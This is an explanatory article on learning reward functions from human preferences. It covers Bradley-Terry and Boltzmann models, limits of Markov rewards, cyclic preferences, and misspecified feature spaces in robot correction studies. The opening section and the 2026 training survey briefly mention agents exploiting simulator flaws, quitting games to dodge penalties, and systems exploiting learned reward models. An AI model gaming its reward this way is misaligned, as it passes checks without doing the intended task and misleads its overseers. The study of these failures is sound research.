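# Why human preferences are hard to model with a reward function

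## How a reward function is learned from human behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function determines the reward by giving a number to each step of the agent's behaviour. Engineers traditionally write this function by hand. This is fairly easy for a board game, where a win can count as one point. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is hard for a household robot or a car in city traffic. Agents with badly written reward functions have exploited flaws in their simulators or left a game early to avoid negative scores.

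In reward learning, engineers collect evidence of what people want, usually choices between two pieces of behaviour or demonstrations of a task, and fit a reward function to that evidence. They then train the agent on the fitted function. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) trace the method back to the economic theory of revealed preference, which holds that one can learn about an actor's goals from what the actor does. They credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the method's present form, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

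Engineers who learn a reward function from a person's behaviour assume that the person has one, and that the behaviour reveals it through a rule the engineers know. Either assumption may be false.

### States, rewards and values

Suppose an agent moves around a three-by-three grid with a goal in the top right corner. Its state is the square it is on, and its actions are up, down, left and right. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is. Every move earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, where the episode ends. In this grid, actions always have the intended effect and all rewards count in full, but in more complex worlds chance may affect where an action leads, and a discount factor may shrink later rewards. Researchers call this type of world a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on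 how the agent got there.

The return is the sum of the rewards along a path. From the centre square the shortest route to the goal takes two moves, so the best possible return is −2. This is the centre's optimal value. A state's optimal value is the total future reward expected from it if every later decision is the best one. The bottom left corner, four moves away, has an optimal value of −4. An action's value is the immediate reward plus the optimal value of the square it leads to. From the centre, up and right are worth −2 each. Down and left are worth −4 each, because the agent wastes one move going and another coming back.

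### Learning from comparisons

In the most common arrangement the person sees two segments, short stretches of behaviour, and picks the better one. The person never supplies a number. To get numbers out of picks, the learner needs a preference model, an assumed rule that turns a reward function into the probability of each pick. Most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every option a score and sets

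P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability of picking A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 5 in A's favour gives one above 0.99. When the options are segments, the usual score is the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the segment.

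To fit a reward function to people's picks, the learner starts with an arbitrary function, often a neural network with random weights, and uses it to compute the probability of each pick. The cross-entropy loss for a pick is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the function scores A at 2 and B at 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. The learner adds up the losses over the dataset and adjusts the function to reduce the total, which is equivalent to finding the reward function that makes the observed picks most likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

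The learner infers how much better A is than B from how often people disagree with themselves or with each other, because the comparisons don't measure this directly. If A wins 73 comparisons out of 100, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. If A wins 99, the best gap is about 4.6. If A wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. Inferring the strength of a preference from the error rate is valid only if people make errors in the way the model assumes.

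The choice of score also affects the model's predictions. Suppose one segment in the grid goes from the bottom left corner to the centre, and another goes from the centre back to the corner. Each has a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either, although the first consists of two good moves and the second of two bad ones. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) open *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* with a similar pair and suspect that their readers will prefer the good moves. They propose a score called regret, which measures how far decisions fall short of the best ones.

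### Learning from demonstrations

Instead of comparing, the person may simply do the task while the learner watches. Inferring a reward function from such demonstrations goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning. Here too the learner needs a rule that links reward to behaviour. It cannot suppose that people always act perfectly, since a single slip would then rule out the true reward function altogether. The usual rule is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

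P(action a in state s) = exp(β × value of a) / (sum of exp(β × value of b) over all available actions b).

β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person comes closer to choosing only the best ones. Whenever β is above 0, worse mistakes are rarer than mild ones. With two options and β = 1, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, so learning from comparisons and learning from demonstrations make much the same assumptions about human error. Knox and colleagues note that economists and psychologists call the formula the Luce-Shepard choice rule.

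The learner then uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each candidate reward function is. It multiplies the candidate's prior probability by the probability of the observed actions under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the learner knows that each move loses one point but not where the goal is, and thinks the top right and bottom right corners are equally likely. The person starts in the centre and moves up. With β = 1, the probability of that move is 0.44 if the goal is in the top right corner and 0.06 if it is in the bottom right, in which case moving up is a mistake. The learner's probability for the top right corner therefore rises from 50 to 88 per cent.

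If the person had moved right instead, the learner would have learned nothing about the goal, because that move is equally good for both goals. A person who wanted to be understood would therefore go up first, but the Boltzmann formula doesn't account for that wish. Kaufmann and colleagues list other problems with demonstrations: the reward generally can't be robustly identified from them, a learner struggles to outperform its demonstrator, and people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

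### Reward models for language models

For a chatbot's reward model, each segment is one whole response, and the prompt is the starting state. People, or increasingly other language models, see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model is a neural network that gives each response a single score, usually taken at the final token (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It is trained with the loss given above. The developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

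Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that the Bradley-Terry model assumes preferences depend only on differences in reward and are transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will most likely prefer A to C. They judge that both assumptions fail in practice. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, has the same problem. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but its loss is derived from the same Bradley-Terry formula.

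How much of this method is still used in 2026 depends on the task. Where a computer can check the answer, as with mathematics that has a known solution or code that must pass tests, developers commonly reward correct output without human comparisons. For other tasks, practice varies. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from a Chinese laboratory, describes replacing conventional scalar reward models on hard-to-verify tasks with a language model that grades output using rubrics (written criteria) and a small set of human annotations. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another Chinese model, describes a mixture of fixed rules, learned reward models and language-model graders; the learned models give steady signals and train efficiently, but the system under training can exploit them more easily. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes checkers for logic, code and science, a rubric for research reports,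 and, for tasks without a verifiable answer, a model that compares each response with a fixed reference and converts its confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) still includes a stage of reinforcement learning against a Bradley-Terry reward model, but warns that such scores are "unbounded and noisy". *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) fits new reward models to human preference data with the standard loss. Nobody outside the laboratories can give exact proportions, because developers document their use of rubrics only in part, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). Rubrics also still require judgement, since they make the reward depend strongly on the quality of the grader, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes.

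### Two assumptions that can fail

Every learner described so far searches a hypothesis space, the set of reward functions it can consider. It assumes that this set contains the person's own reward function and that its rule from reward to behaviour, whether Bradley-Terry or Boltzmann, describes how the person chooses. If either assumption is false, the learner's model is misspecified.

The grid illustrates the first failure. Suppose the person's real goal is the top left corner, but the learner considers only the top right and bottom right. From the centre the person moves up, and the learner's belief in the top right corner rises to 88 per cent, as before. Then the person moves left, away from that corner, and the learner's belief in it rises to 92 per cent. The move would be a mistake under either candidate, but someone heading for the top right would make it 8 per cent of the time and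 someone heading for the bottom right only 5 per cent. Bayes' rule can only divide belief among the candidates on the list. The sign that something is wrong is that the move is improbable under both of them, whereas a person heading for the top left would make it 61 per cent of the time.

If a person's choices don't fit the model, a goal may be missing from the list of goals, or the list may be complete and the person may err more, or differently, than the Boltzmann formula allows. An engineer can't tell which from the data alone, because a reward function predicts no behaviour until a rule connects it to choices. The same is true of comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the loss measures the likelihood of the data only under the assumed link from reward to choice.

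Some invented figures make the point exact. People choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C 73 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model each gap is about 1, the gap between A and C must be about 2, and A should beat C 88 per cent of the time. The observed figure is 79 per cent. Something is wrong, but there are at least two ways to put it right:

- Keep one fixed score for each option and change the rule. If people guess at random on 40 per cent of the questions and follow the Bradley-Terry model on the rest, gaps of about 2 between neighbouring options yield 73, 73 and 79 per cent.
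- Keep the rule and give up the fixed scores. If the worth of an option shifts with the option beside it, a gap of 1.3 between A and C fits the figure, and no reward function in the original hypothesis space was ever going to.

The two repairs differ by a factor of two in how much better they make A than B. Sometimes a wrong model fits the choices just as well as the right one, so the fit gives no warning. For example, a person who tends to pick the option with the higher score gives the same answers, with the same frequency, as a person who has the opposite scores and tends to pick the lower one. No number of comparisons can tell them apart. The extra information has to come from outside the choices. Questions with a known right answer, for instance, would give an estimate of how often people guess.

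*From Approximation to Emergence* treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, useful because it yields a simple loss. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour that results. These criteria are sensible, but accuracy on held-back comparisons tests the reward function and the Bradley-Terry rule together, whereas an agent that optimises the learned reward function uses it without the rule.

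In a well-known 2023 statement of the problem, Casper and colleagues called the standard approach to fitting a reward model to human values "a doubly-misspecified problem". The first fault is that an individual's values are difficult to represent with a reward function, and the second is that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. These faults differ from the two assumptions above, since the missing hypothesis and the wrong rule both fall under the first. For particular failures, they cite Knox and colleagues on regret, Andreea Bobu and colleagues on the hypothesis space, and Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan on pedagogic behaviour (acting in order to teach).

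They class the difficulty of representing one person's values as fundamental, meaning that overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. But in an appendix they call the case marginal and expect better modelling to ease the difficulty in practice. They expect this to help only up to a point, because nobody can model context perfectly and it is doubtful whether rewards can express everything people want. Modelling human irrationality more faithfully can also make the reward harder to learn. In the invented example above, a learner that allows for guessing has to estimate both the guessing rate and the scores from the same answers.

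## Whether a person's preferences fit any reward function

Some researchers hold that a reward function can express anything a person might want. The computer scientist Richard Sutton put this view forward in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, proposing that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) specifies exactly which conditions a preference must meet for the hypothesis to hold, but neither confirms nor refutes it.

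### Five conditions on a preference

Bowling and colleagues begin with preferences and derive the numbers from them. The person compares gambles over histories (sequences of observations and actions), such as a 30 per cent chance of one history and a 70 per cent chance of another. The gambles matter because choices between guaranteed outcomes show only the order of someone's preferences, not their strength.

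Four of the conditions, or axioms, come from the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

- **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
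- **Continuity.** If the person ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, then some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

A person who meets all four conditions chooses as though each history had a utility, and prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.

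This gives one number for each whole history. A reward function in the usual sense is Markov, which means that the number for a step depends on that step alone. To get from one to the other, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step t in front of two histories A and B. The axiom requires that

utility of (t, then A) − utility of (t, then B) = γ(t) × (utility of A − utility of B),

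where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. A shared first step may shrink the difference between two futures but never reverse it. The original statement avoids utilities and describes an indifference between two gambles. If γ(t) is 1, for example, a person who faces A and B with equal probability doesn't care which of them the extra step delays.

They prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

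utility of (t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × utility of h

for every history h. Applying the formula step by step gives the familiar sum of discounted rewards.

People could plausibly break any of these axioms. Someone who has no view on how to weigh justice against mercy, rather than finding them equal, breaks completeness. A parent who would not accept any risk of injury to a child, however small, for a better view breaks continuity. In a standard example from decision theory, a parent with one sweet and two children thinks it equally good to give the sweet to either child, but better to toss a coin. This breaks independence, which implies that a toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either one. Someone who prefers curry to pasta tonight, unless they had curry last night, breaks temporal γ-indifference.

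Decades of psychological research have shown that people's choices violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues respond that a person's goal is distinct from their behaviour, so someone whose choices violate the axioms may still have a goal that fits a reward function. This is a fair defence of the reward hypothesis, but it doesn't much help a reward learner, which has only behaviour to learn from and so needs a model of how people err to infer their goals.

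### A task that no Markov reward can express

Even a simple wish can break the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two hotel rooms and leaves red or white flowers in each. The owner wants the rooms to differ and doesn't mind which one gets the red. The robot's state is the room it is in, and its choice of flowers has no effect on where it goes next. A policy is a rule that fixes the action in every state, so there are four policies. Call the rewards for red and white a and b in room 1, and c and d in room 2. If both rooms count equally, the values are:

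| Room 1 | Room 2 | Value | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | white | a + d | yes |
| white | red | b + c | yes |
| red | red | a + c | no |
| white | white | b + d | no |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be larger, so no choice of the four rewards works. Discounting, or visiting one room more often, multiplies a and b by one weight and c and d by another, but the two sums stay equal.

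*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) presents this task without the flowers and shows that no Markov reward function can capture it, even if actions affect where the agent goes. Any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its choice in a single state. Changing either acceptable policy in one state produces an unacceptable one, which a suitable reward function would have to rank lower. Both acceptable policies would therefore have to be optimal, but then either action is optimal in either state and all four policies tie. The same problem arises for the task of always moving in one direction across a grid, where any direction is acceptable as long as the agent keeps to it.

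A learner that fits Markov rewards to the owner's comparisons can't learn the owner's preference for different flowers. In each comparison, the owner sees two segments that each cover one visit to each room. The flowers match in one segment and differ in the other, and the owner always picks the segment where they differ. If all such pairs come up equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit with partial return gives red and white the same reward in each room, so it predicts a 50 per cent chance for every pick, however many comparisons the learner has.

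An engineer who needs only one acceptable policy can still get it with a reward function. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a reward of +1 for each action the chosen policy would take and −1 for any other makes that policy optimal. The engineer could reward red in room 1 and white in room 2, and the owner would be satisfied. But this reward function gives the reverse arrangement the lowest reward of the four, although the owner likes it just as much. If only white flowers are available for room 1, the robot will still put white in room 2, and the rooms will match.

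Abel and colleagues tested how often such tasks arise by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checking whether any reward function fit each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no fitting reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These shares don't estimate how often a person's goal can't be expressed as a reward function, because the sets were random and not based on what people want. The checking method runs in polynomial time and either returns a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists.

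They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments without any single function suiting both. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn a reward function in one environment and use it in another. Abel and Ho (2026) overstate the main theorem when they informally restate it in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, claiming that every finite environment has a task no reward function can express. In an environment with only one state, an engineer can always reward exactly the acceptable actions.

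### Multipliers, risk and constraints

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace the fifth axiom with the requirement that a person can ignore the past when comparing futures. This gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier that applies to everything afterwards, rather than a reward alone. Suppose packing a camera has a reward of −1 because it takes effort, and a multiplier of 2 because it doubles the pleasure of a trip. If the trip is worth 3 points without the camera, packing it brings the total to −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, a gain of 2. If the trip is worth half a point, packing it brings the total to 0, a loss of half a point. No fixed reward for packing the camera is right in both cases.

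The discount γ(t) in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues is the same kind of multiplier, except that it cannot exceed 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get a plain sum of rewards, in which every multiplier is 1. They warn that inverse reinforcement learning may give inadequate results if the person's preferences don't satisfy additivity.

Attitudes to risk cause a different problem. Suppose the agent first receives 0 or 1 point with equal probability, then chooses whether to take one more. The person dislikes variability and judges a plan by its mean return minus three times its variance. Always taking the extra point gives a return of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the plan scores 0.75. Taking the extra point only after a 0 gives exactly 1 every time and scores 1. The better plan depends on what happened earlier, so an agent that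 sees only its present state can't follow it.

Bowling and colleagues give an example of this kind. They trace the failure to temporal γ-indifference and restore the right behaviour by adding the earlier outcome to the state. But a preference that penalises variance also violates independence, which this repair doesn't fix. By the rule above, a sure return of 2 is better than a sure return of 1, but a coin toss between 2 and 1 scores only 0.75, which is worse than a toss between 1 and 1. Adding the same alternative to both options has reversed the person's ranking, so no utility function can reproduce it.

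Constraints break independence too. A delivery firm might want to maximize profit, provided its deliveries are on time on average. Plan A earns 5 and is on time, plan B earns 10 and is ten minutes late, and plan C earns nothing and is ten minutes early. The firm prefers A to B because B violates the constraint. But a coin toss between B and C is on time and earns 5 on average, while a toss between A and C earns only 2.5, so the firm prefers the toss with B. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate continuity as well.

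Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, treat these cases more generally, deriving necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve an attitude to risk, and what they call modal tasks. Modal tasks concern what is possible as well as what happens, such as never losing the ability to return to the start. In all three classes, Markov rewards cannot express most tasks. "Most" here refers to all mathematically possible tasks, and the ones people commonly set may be easier to express.

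Engineers can often do without Markov rewards and still use dynamic programming, the standard technique for computing values step by step. Abel and Ho list constrained and risk-sensitive goals as more expressive than Markov reward and compatible with dynamic programming. Lexicographic goals, which put one aim strictly before another, are also more expressive but are not compatible with it.

### Preferences that run in a circle

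Markov rewards are less of a problem for chatbots, because the reward model scores a whole response and the score can depend on anything in it. Transitivity still matters, because each response gets only one score.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal A's score minus B's, where the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. Adding the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A therefore gives (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0, where each letter stands for that option's score. So Bradley-Terry scores exist only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. If they do, one can construct the scores by setting one option's score to zero and adding up the log-odds along any path to each of the others. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar,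 2026) gives an equivalent condition in terms of ratios of probabilities.

Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60 per cent of the time. The log-odds of each choice are 0.405, and their sum around the cycle is 1.22. If all three pairs come up equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. Raising A's score would improve the prediction for A against B but worsen the one for C against A. The failure is also hard to see from the average loss, which is 0.693 for this fit and would be 0.673 for a model that predicted the true probabilities.

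The cycle condition is stricter than transitivity. The earlier figures of 73, 73 and 79 per cent fail it because their log-odds sum to 0.66 around the cycle instead of zero. Those three options still have a clear order, and a different rule for turning scores into choice probabilities could fit them with fixed scores. If the majority choices form a cycle, with A usually chosen over B, B over C and C over A, fixed scores cannot fit them under any rule that favours the higher score.

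Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, the fit finds the set of Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones. Distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. The result therefore depends on which comparisons the engineers collected. In the 60 per cent cycle, if A–B and B–C each appear ten times as often as C–A, the best fit puts A about 0.3 above B, and B about 0.3 above C. It predicts that A beats C 65 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 40. If A–B had been the rare pair, B would have come out on top, even though people's preferences were the same.

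More data doesn't remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic comparisons, only some of which followed the Bradley-Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the model was correct and 6.6 points when it was not, although the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. They also report that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if the winning and losing responses to a given prompt are drawn independently of each other. If someone produced the winner by editing the loser, there is reason to suspect that the model doesn't fit.

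How often human judgements form cycles is a separate question. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) assert in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that they often do, citing a 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky among others, but the cycles in their own experiments are synthetic. Ordinary preference data may not be able to answer the question. A dataset with only one pair of responses for each prompt cannot show a cycle, which takes at least three comparisons, and some difference in scores will fit each pair. Measuring cycles properly requires repeated judgements of all three pairs among three responses, preferably from the same person, because pooling answers from people who each have a consistent ranking can produce a cycle. Limited attention can produce one too.

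### Models that can represent a cycle

A general preference model represents each response with a list of coordinates instead of a single score. It computes the log-odds of choosing one response over another from both lists, using a formula whose sign flips when the responses swap places. In two dimensions, each response can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a circle, and the log-odds can be a constant times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the first response's arrow to the second's. If A is at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240, the angles from A to B, B to C and C to A are all 120 degrees. The sine of each angle is about 0.87, so a constant of 0.47 gives log-odds of about 0.41, which reproduces the 60 per cent cycle.

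Huang and colleagues identify a weakness in this arrangement. Add a response D that people prefer to all three. The arrows for A, B and C would all have to lie within the half circle anticlockwise from D, and three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart don't fit into half a circle. Extra dimensions make room for D in this case, but for any fixed number of dimensions there is some cycle that leaves no room for an overall winner. Their solution is to add an ordinary score to the cyclic term:

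log-odds of A over B = (score of A − score of B) + cyclic term for A and B.

D can then have a high score while the arrows represent the cycle. The idea is based on an earlier theorem that, under mild assumptions, any pattern of preferences splits uniquely into a ranking and a purely cyclic remainder. In the 60 per cent example the ranking part is zero, which is why the Bradley-Terry fit produced no order.

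The evidence that this helps with real preferences is weak. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, where a model must usually pick the best of four responses, the combined model averaged 57.6 per cent with a small language model as its base, compared with 55.9 for Bradley-Terry and 56.4 for the best general preference model. With a larger base, the figures were 71.0, 70.1 and 70.1. Huang and colleagues found differences of similar size when they removed components from their own model, and with the larger base, two of the reduced versions scored higher than the full one. The combined model did better in their direct test of cycles, where it found an overall winner sooner than the general preference model and ended with higher accuracy. But they had constructed those cycles from ratings on several criteria in an existing dataset.

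A cycle also means there is no best response for the developers to train the chatbot to give. In the 60 per cent example, a chatbot that always gives response A loses to one that always gives C. Researchers who use these models therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of responses that no rival beats more than half the time. In the example, the chatbot would give each response one third of the time. A flat Bradley-Terry fit does little harm, since it rewards all three responses equally. Uneven sampling does more harm when it produces a false winner and the developers train the chatbot towards it.

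### What a longer memory repairs

A common reply to these examples is that the state leaves something out. In the hotel example, adding the colour of the flowers that the robot last left increases the number of states from two to four. A Markov reward can then express the owner's wish by giving 1 point for choosing the other colour. A similar change works for the parent with one sweet if "Ben gets it after a fair toss" counts as a different outcome from "Ben gets it because I chose him".

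Bowling and colleagues show that rewards can represent any preference that satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms if each reward can depend on the whole history so far. The reward for a step is the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so temporal γ-indifference is no longer necessary. However, whoever computes the reward may need to remember everything that has happened.

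A reward on whole histories also takes a lot of data to learn. Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. If the hotel owner's reward could depend on the colour of the last flowers left, a learner with no other assumptions would have 8 numbers to estimate: two rooms, two previous colours and two choices. If it could depend on the last 10 colours, there would be 4,096, and for the last 20 about 4.2 million. Each comparison supplies at most one bit of information. Neural networks need less data because they generalise from similar histories, but this works only if the features they rely on include the ones the person cares about.

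Some of the earlier failures remain no matter how much memory is added. The delivery firm cares about average punctuality, and the risk-averse person cares about variance. Both are properties of a whole gamble, so they can't be determined from a single history, however detailed.

A reward function also can't represent cyclic preferences, even when the options are complete histories. The construction starts from a utility function, which exists only if the preferences are transitive. If a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can fit all three preferences. Adding detail to the options helps only if it includes the rival option, so that "A beside B" and "A beside C" get separate scores. Those scores can fit any set of answers, because no option ever appears in two different comparisons. For the same reason, they can't be used to predict the preference in a new pair, or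 to choose a response for a person who will see only one.

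## When the right reward is missing from the learner's hypothesis space

Even when a reward function fits a person's preferences perfectly, a learner can't find it unless its hypothesis space includes that function. Usually the missing piece is a feature. A feature is a quantity that the learner computes from the state, such as the height of a robot's hand above a table. Many reward learners in robotics assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

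reward = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The hypothesis space is then the set of possible weights. Leaving a feature off the list has the same effect as fixing its weight at zero, however much the person cares about it.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2018) gives the example of a robot arm working over a table next to a person. She pushes the arm away because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people. Her push also brings the arm slightly closer to the table, so the robot infers that she wants the arm lower and keeps it lower for the rest of the task.

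### Why ordinary uncertainty gives no warning

A learner that keeps a probability for every hypothesis, instead of committing to one, can still make this mistake. As in the grid with the missing goal, Bayes' rule only divides belief among the listed hypotheses, and even the best of them may explain the push very badly.

Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses about what the person wants, and she has two options, to push or to do nothing. Doing nothing scores 0 under both hypotheses. The push takes effort and achieves little that either hypothesis values, so it scores −5 under the first and −8 under the second. The Boltzmann formula gives these probabilities for the push:

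| Rationality β | If the first hypothesis is true | If the second is true | Ratio | Belief in the first after one push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67% | 0.034% | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 31% | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |

The last column assumes that the robot started with equal belief in both hypotheses. With β fixed at 1, one push makes the robot 95 per cent sure of the first hypothesis, although a person with that reward function would have pushed less than once in a hundred times. A second push would raise the ratio to about 400 to 1. With β at 0.1, the robot expects a lot of error, so the same push barely changes its beliefs about what she wants.

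Suppose the robot doesn't know β either, and starts with equal belief in all four combinations of hypothesis and β. After one push, its belief that β is 0.1 rises to 99 per cent, because under either hypothesis only a very erratic person would be likely to push this way. Its belief in the first hypothesis rises only to 55 per cent.

### Learning less from input the robot can't explain

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) infers β, which it calls the situational confidence, together with the reward weights. If some set of weights explains the person's behaviour well, the robot's belief settles on those weights and a high β. If none does, the belief spreads over all the weights, with a low β. When β = 0, every hypothesis predicts the same random behaviour, so the robot keeps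 its initial beliefs.

A low β indicates low confidence only if the weights have a fixed overall size, because doubling every weight and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. The robot can respond to low confidence by stopping to ask for clarification, or by discarding the input and carrying on.

To test the method on demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it brought a cup of coffee down from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and computed the probability of each demonstration relative to 1,500 machine-generated paths.

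The method gave the results it should both when the robot had the relevant feature and when it didn't. When participants were told to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the correct weights. When they were told to keep the cup away from their bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the belief spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the confidence further.

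Two further tests went less well. The researchers repeated the instruction about the body with a different starting position, and some of the paths that avoided the person also stayed far from the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. The robot doesn't detect a missing feature if a listed feature happens to vary with it. In the other test, participants had to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot had a feature for this. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the best path dropped to the table at once and stayed close to it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, and the robot couldn't draw a clear answer from a single demonstration, but it identified the correct weights from all 12 together.

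Physical corrections are harder to handle, because the robot has to respond while it is still moving and has no time to compare every combination of weights and β. The 2018 method therefore estimates β from how efficient the push was:

1. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and measures how much each feature changes.
2. It calculates the gentlest push that would have produced the same changes.
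3. It computes β = k / (2 × (size of the actual push squared − size of the gentlest push squared)), where k is the number of dimensions the push can vary in.
4. It converts β into a probability that the person meant to correct a feature on the list. The conversion relies on example pushes from people whom the researchers had told what to correct.
5. It changes the weights in the usual direction, but by a smaller amount the less likely it is that the push concerned a listed feature. Earlier methods always made the full change.

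Suppose the push has two dimensions and the robot's only feature is height. A person pushes with 3 units of force sideways and 1 unit down. The downward part alone would have changed the height just as much, so β is 2 / (2 × (10 − 1)), or about 0.11. If someone pushes 1 unit down and only 0.3 sideways, β is about 11. An earlier method would change the weights by the same amount in both cases, since the height changes equally, but with the new method the robot learns much less from the first push.

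Bobu and colleagues first checked the estimate on recorded pushes. Twelve people each corrected a robot arm's distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of its cup, while the robot followed a fixed path and learned nothing. The researchers then computed β with different features removed from the robot's list. β was significantly higher when the list contained the feature the person had meant to correct (p = 0.0017), and close to zero otherwise. Pushes aimed at missing features still changed the listed ones noticeably, which is how the unintended learning arises.

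The researchers then ran an in-person study with 12 participants, who each used the old and new methods without knowing how either worked. In two of the four tasks the robot carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each pair, the robot lacked the feature that the participant had to correct. The researchers showed participants the desired path first, so that everyone was teaching the same thing, and measured how far the robot's features ended up from those of that path. The new method got significantly closer when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and there was no significant difference when it was present, although a study this small could easily miss a slight disadvantage. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task the way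 they wanted or at understanding how they wanted it done.

That last result is unsurprising, because the method only prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing. The robot's arm will still come too close to the person who pushed it away, and she will have to push it again next time.

A low β also doesn't distinguish a missing feature from a careless person, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge. More demonstrations will average out occasional carelessness, as they did for the table, but if a feature is missing, they will at best confirm that something is wrong.

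### Adding the missing feature

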